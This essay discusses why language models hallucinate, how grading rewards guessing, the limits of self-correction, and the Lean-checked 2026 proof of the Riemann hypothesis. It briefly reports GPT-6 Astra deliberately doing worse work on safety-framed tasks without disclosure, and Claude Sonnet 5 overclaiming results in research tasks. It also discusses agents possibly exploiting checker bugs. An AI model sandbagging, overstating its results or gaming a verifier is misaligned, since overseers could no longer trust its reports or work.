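Kalai and colleagues think that later training often fails to do this because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

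"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and no answer scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6.

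Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different penalties for mistakes. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty was larger, so they took some account of it, but they still answered far too often. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

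The model's scores improved when it answered each question twice and declined if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors, so inconsistency between a model's answers carries some information about whether it is wrong. It also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to adopt the check.

### Current rates of error

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge whose score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, with no penalty for refusing to answer. When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

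The scores have since risen a long way. The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) and earlier versions of the leaderboard. The percentages of wrong and other answers follow from the published accuracy and net score. "Other" covers refusals and partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Other | Wrong as a share of all answers that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
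| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because for the latest version Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

Most of the fall in wrong answers seems to come from getting more questions right. The "other" column has barely changed, and when Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Other models do this much less often. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4 per cent of such cases.

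A model evidently doesn't need to be large to show restraint, since the very small LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8 per cent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists as a misconception the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. A low rate shows that a model avoids bad answers, but not that it recognizes them, because a system that refused every question would score zero. To learn whether it recognizes them, we also need to know how many good answers it gives.

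### Changing an answer and improving it

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could find their own mistakes by going back over their work without outside help, such as being told that an answer was wrong. The models struggled, and sometimes their answers got worse.

A model with some ability to spot errors can still lower its score by revising its answers. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 answers right at first. When it reviews them, it corrects 9 of the 30 wrong answers but replaces 14 of the 70 right ones with wrong ones. Its score falls to 65, even though it was more likely to change a wrong answer (30 per cent) than a right one (20 per cent). It would have reported finding 23 mistakes, but 14 of those answers were right.

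In general, if a is the first score as a proportion, f is the proportion of wrong answers that the model fixes and s is the proportion of right answers that it spoils, then

new score = a + (1 − a)f − as

Checking helps only if (1 − a)f > as. For a given f, then, a model that starts with more right answers must spoil a smaller share of them. If f is 30 per cent, checking helps the model in the example only if it spoils less than about 13 per cent of its right answers. For a model that starts with 90 per cent right, the limit is about 3 per cent.

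Huang and colleagues asked models to review finished answers, but reasoning models can also catch an error while they are still working. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* by planting errors in models' written reasoning and letting the models continue. Many recovered, including some without special training for long reasoning. They sometimes pointed out the error and sometimes carried on with the right value without mentioning it. Silver and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning strengthens an ability the models already had.

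The researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly what needed repair and could tell whether the model had repaired it. A repair is better evidence of correction than a phrase such as "wait, that is wrong", which a model may have learned to write because it often comes before a good answer. But a model that can repair planted errors may not be able to repair its own, which are presumably the errors it finds plausible.

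Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers should teach models to correct their mistakes, because reasoning that contains a mistake earns the reward only if the model repairs it. Nobody has to define what counts as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues give an example of what longer reasoning can do. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and found one. It avoided the mistake by using a better procedure, which isn't quite the same as noticing a mistake and correcting it.

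*Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (mid-2025) described the "aha moments" in which models correct themselves as promising but isolated. By 2026 models were carrying out long research projects, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's most common failure, found in 82 of the tasks, was labeled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which suggests that the agent noticed a problem but did not fix it. In 77 of the tasks it also claimed more than its results supported.

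Noticing an error and repairing it can therefore happen separately. Silver and colleagues' models sometimes repaired an error without mentioning it, while Claude Sonnet 5 apparently often mentioned errors without repairing them. Outside checks help because they don't depend on whether the model acts on its doubts. A program keeps failing its tests, and a proof checker keeps rejecting a proof, until something changes. Bad output isn't always a mistake, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks framed as safety research and didn't disclose it.

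### Are models indifferent to truth?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for models' false statements. They prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On this view, a model asked for a country's capital produces text that sounds right, whether or not the answer is correct.

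This fits pretraining quite well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier theory of hallucination by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training text, without reference to the world. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" in this sense if it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

The experiments give some evidence that a trained model's states are related to truth. If a model's confidence varies and is well calibrated on factual questions, it must depend on something that correlates with being right. The two-answer check worked because inconsistent answers were more often wrong. Silver and colleagues' models often returned to the right value after someone gave them a wrong one.

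Hicks and colleagues could accept all this, because a bullshitter may know the truth and not care. Guessing is better evidence for their view than ignorance is. A model that gives three different birthdays when told to answer only if it knows behaves much like a student who bluffs in an exam. But students who bluff in exams aren't usually indifferent to truth outside them. They bluff because the marking rewards it, and Kalai and colleagues give the same explanation for models. If better marking makes a model stop guessing, a sceptic may still say that it was only ever responding to the marking.

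Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a way to discuss this without deciding what a model cares about. They ask what would make one of its internal states defective. A false belief is defective because truth is the standard for beliefs. If someone falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective even if it makes him a more confident cook. Imagining the same thing would not be defective just because it is false.

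Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world. They then argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its states are defective only if they make its predictions worse. Even an internal model of the world would not change this, because a simple but false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better than a true one. So they agree with much of the charge of indifference when it is about pretraining.

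They think further training can change the standard, because rewarding truthful answers can make truth part of the function of a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a similar account of feedback training. Both accounts face the difficulty that raters can reward only what they believe is true.

In the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues study, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. This favours internal states that get the facts right, but it doesn't favour silence when the system lacks such a state. Training of this kind could therefore produce a system that has something like beliefs but habitually answers even when it has none. Hicks and colleagues' charge that models are indifferent to truth would then be right when the system invents a birthday and wrong when it names the capital of Australia. They treat the two cases alike, which seems reasonable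 for a base model but too simple for one that developers have trained to be accurate.

The same distinction affects whether we should call a model irrational when it contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a toaster can't violate the norms of rationality, because they don't apply to it, whereas a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't does violate them. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others, depending on whether truth is the standard for a model's states.

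After GPT-4o wrote an example of a concept in one conversation, it often denied in another that the example fit the concept. Its parameters were the same in both conversations, so it hadn't changed its mind by learning something in between, as a person can without being incoherent. If GPT-4o has beliefs, the contradiction is a defect in them by the standards that apply to beliefs. This falls short of the answerability that Haugeland wanted, because a belief can be defective without the defect mattering to anyone. If GPT-4o has no beliefs, its two answers are inconsistent in the way that two editions of an encyclopedia can be, and only readers have a reason to work out which is right.

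## The computer-checked proofs of 2026

When a chatbot contradicts itself, readers have to work out which answer is right, but mathematicians can have a program check a proof written in a formal language. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step, so nobody can object that the proof merely looks correct, though the check doesn't settle whether Claude understood it.

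### How Lean rejects a step

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. People writing proofs in Lean can build on the nearly 300,000 theorems in its library, Mathlib.

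Suppose an AI system has to show that two even numbers add up to an even number. It may assume that a = m + m and b = n + n, and it has to prove that a + b = (m + n) + (m + n). If the two assumptions have the names ha and hb, it might write:

```
rw [ha]
rw [hb]
rfl
```

The first line replaces a with m + m, and the second replaces b with n + n. This leaves m + m + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n) to prove. The third line works only if the two sides are the same expression once Lean has unpacked all the definitions. They aren't, because the letters come in a different order, so Lean rejects the line and displays the two sides.

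The software around the model adds this error message to the model's input, and the model writes another version. A good second attempt replaces "rfl" with "ring", a Mathlib command that applies the ordinary rules of algebra, and Lean accepts the proof. If the system had tried to prove that a + b = m + n, which is false unless both numbers are zero, no command would have worked, and the system would have had to change the claim.

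Nobody has to trust "ring" itself, because such commands generate a more detailed proof that must then pass Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the small trusted component that checks every proof.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version that also allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it will pass.

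### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as its input, equals zero only where the real part of the input is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This implies a limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate gives about 78,628. A formula that follows from the hypothesis caps the error there at about 550, and it also caps the error for numbers far too large for anyone to check by counting.

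The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one.

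The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too.

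Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who led. Alpöge says he had the two of them combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and he found the right situation in which to imitate it. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example concerns Stepanov's older proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. The proof relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over something equals zero, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude considered chaining constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X long, which is a thousand links if X is a million.

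This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Lean can't confirm it, because a formal proof doesn't record who had which idea. But Alpöge had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit, and he gave much of it away.

### What the search adds

The proof would be just as valid if the ants in Mandelkern and Linzen's picnic example had formed its 17 million lines by accident, so its correctness can't show that the author understood anything. How the author found the proof is better evidence of whether the author understood it.

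No published proof existed, so memorization is not a plausible explanation here, though it might be for a well-known exam question. Luck is not plausible either. If each of the 175,187 files had a 99 per cent chance of being right at the first attempt, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be less than 1 in 10^764. To have an even chance of getting them all right, the system could have a failure rate of only about one file in 250,000. So almost certainly something found and repaired many mistakes, although the calculation can't show how Claude, Lean and Alpöge divided this work.

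Detecting mistakes doesn't require understanding. Lean's kernel does it more reliably than any mathematician, and hardly anyone would say the kernel understands prime numbers. Repairing mistakes doesn't always require understanding either. In the proof about even numbers, a program that tried every command on a list would eventually reach "ring".

That method fails in a long proof, because Lean rejects invalid steps but not useless ones. A system could rewrite a + b as b + a and back forever, and Lean would accept every line. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, with ten valid choices at each, and only one sequence reaches the theorem. There are 10^30 sequences, and a system that learns of failure only at the end can't try them all. Someone or something has to judge that a route won't lead to the theorem while every step on it is still correct. Lean doesn't provide that judgment, so it had to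 come from Claude or Alpöge.

AI systems have quickly come to need less human help with formalizing proofs. Hales reports that when Math Inc. had an AI system formalize the prime number theorem in September 2025, people had to step in whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic's system produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that this proof followed a 1995 exposition, so the system mainly had to get the steps right. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and Alpöge also had to find the argument.

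Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which a research version of Claude, after failing to prove the hypothesis, made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the function's zeros are where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent.

Such work is hard to describe without saying that the system responded to its mistakes. Together, Claude and Lean correct errors over much longer stretches than the models that reviewed their own answers without outside help. To find out whether Claude also misrepresented something each time it made a mistake, researchers would have to examine its internal states, as they did with the Othello network.

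### Whose standard?

A follower of Haugeland can grant all this and reply that the standard was never Claude's. Riemann posed the problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote a formal statement of it for Mathlib. Other people built the program that determines which steps count as valid. On this view, a rejected line is an error by the standards of Lean's users, and Claude only produced text until Lean stopped rejecting it.

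Human mathematicians also rely on standards they didn't set. They inherit their axioms, definitions and usually their problems, and referees decide whether their papers are good enough. Some now rely on Lean as well. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses it to verify his own results. Nobody concludes from this that Taylor has no standards of his own, so relying on an outside check can't disqualify Claude either.

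A better way to draw the distinction is to test whether a system notices that the formal statement itself is wrong, as a mathematician can and as any competent reader of Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem would. Suppose someone asks a system to prove Fermat's theorem but mistakenly states it for every n that is both at least 3 and less than 3. There is no such n, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. A system that aims only at passing Lean's check will submit that proof, while one that holds itself to a mathematical standard should report that this isn't Fermat's theorem, even if nobody asked. Researchers could run this test with many kinds of misstatement, though a sceptic might attribute good results to training.

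Breitner mentions a related worry, that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen any agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is mildly encouraging, but such bugs are rare, so even an agent that aimed only to pass the check would seldom have had one to exploit.

People don't always set the whole standard either. In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. People chose the theorem, but according to Xena, its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI generated. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's code proved it.

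### What mathematicians mean by understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing solutions faster and faster will cut this process short.

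Solving a famous problem, like passing the exams that Mancoridis and colleagues discussed, is weaker evidence of insight if a machine can do it in a way that people can't.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of insight without a solution. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's theorem for cubes and looked at the differences between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He found that taking differences repeatedly for nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1). He never proved the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying.

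Not everyone thinks that AI threatens understanding of this kind. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan agrees that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why, but he finds it strange that institutions spent decades rewarding output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. András Juhász, in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), wants the field to enlarge public understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

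These arguments are mostly about whether people will understand what machines prove. The results of 2026 differ a good deal in this respect:

| Result | Checking | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, July | A short calculation | Terence Tao published a "digestion" the same month |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, November | Lean | Experts worked through the proof and understood it |
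| Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean | Still at an early stage |

The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map has a nonzero constant for a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample on 19 July. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Checking a counterexample can be as simple as computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted that this one was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Anyone can therefore confirm the answer without knowing how someone might have thought of it, which is what Tao's digestion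 set out to explain.

Under the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the conjecture on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

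In November, nobody could yet say the same of the Riemann proof. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who trusted the computer check but said, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Alpöge himself admitted he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judged the proof too long and rough to show whether it contained the new ideas people had hoped for. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

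None of this measures what Claude understands. Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but that doesn't show that the model did, since people can find meaning in a pattern that nobody intended. And a model could understand a proof that no person has managed to follow, just as an author may understand a paper that baffles the referees.

Asking the model to explain or simplify the proof would be more informative. Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its gaps are only weak evidence that they could not explain the argument, because he had been working on it for only two days. The shortened proof is better evidence in Claude's favour, because the medallists count simplification among the steps that lead to understanding. But Sernau and his colleagues also contributed to it, and removing repetition can shorten code without making the ideas clearer.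 The edition meant for reading is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one.

### Who answers for an error

Mathematicians disagree about whether an AI system can be an author. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. But a system might deserve credit for an idea even if it can't take responsibility for it, for example by withdrawing the paper if the idea turns out to be wrong.

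Buzzard reports that three of the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI released in October have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, and a formal proof of the main theorem would have caught such an error. But for about 38 of the 290 results that did come with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who took the code as a guarantee would have been wrong about what Lean had checked. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper.

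In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes giving a promising argument from one model to two or three others and asking them to find what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, and he takes responsibility for reading the argument critically himself.

Alpöge announced that his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, a figure that Lean could not check and that news reports repeated. Three days later, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), he said the number had been a joke and apologized for the confusion. He also admitted that his code was full of rubbish, though it compiled.
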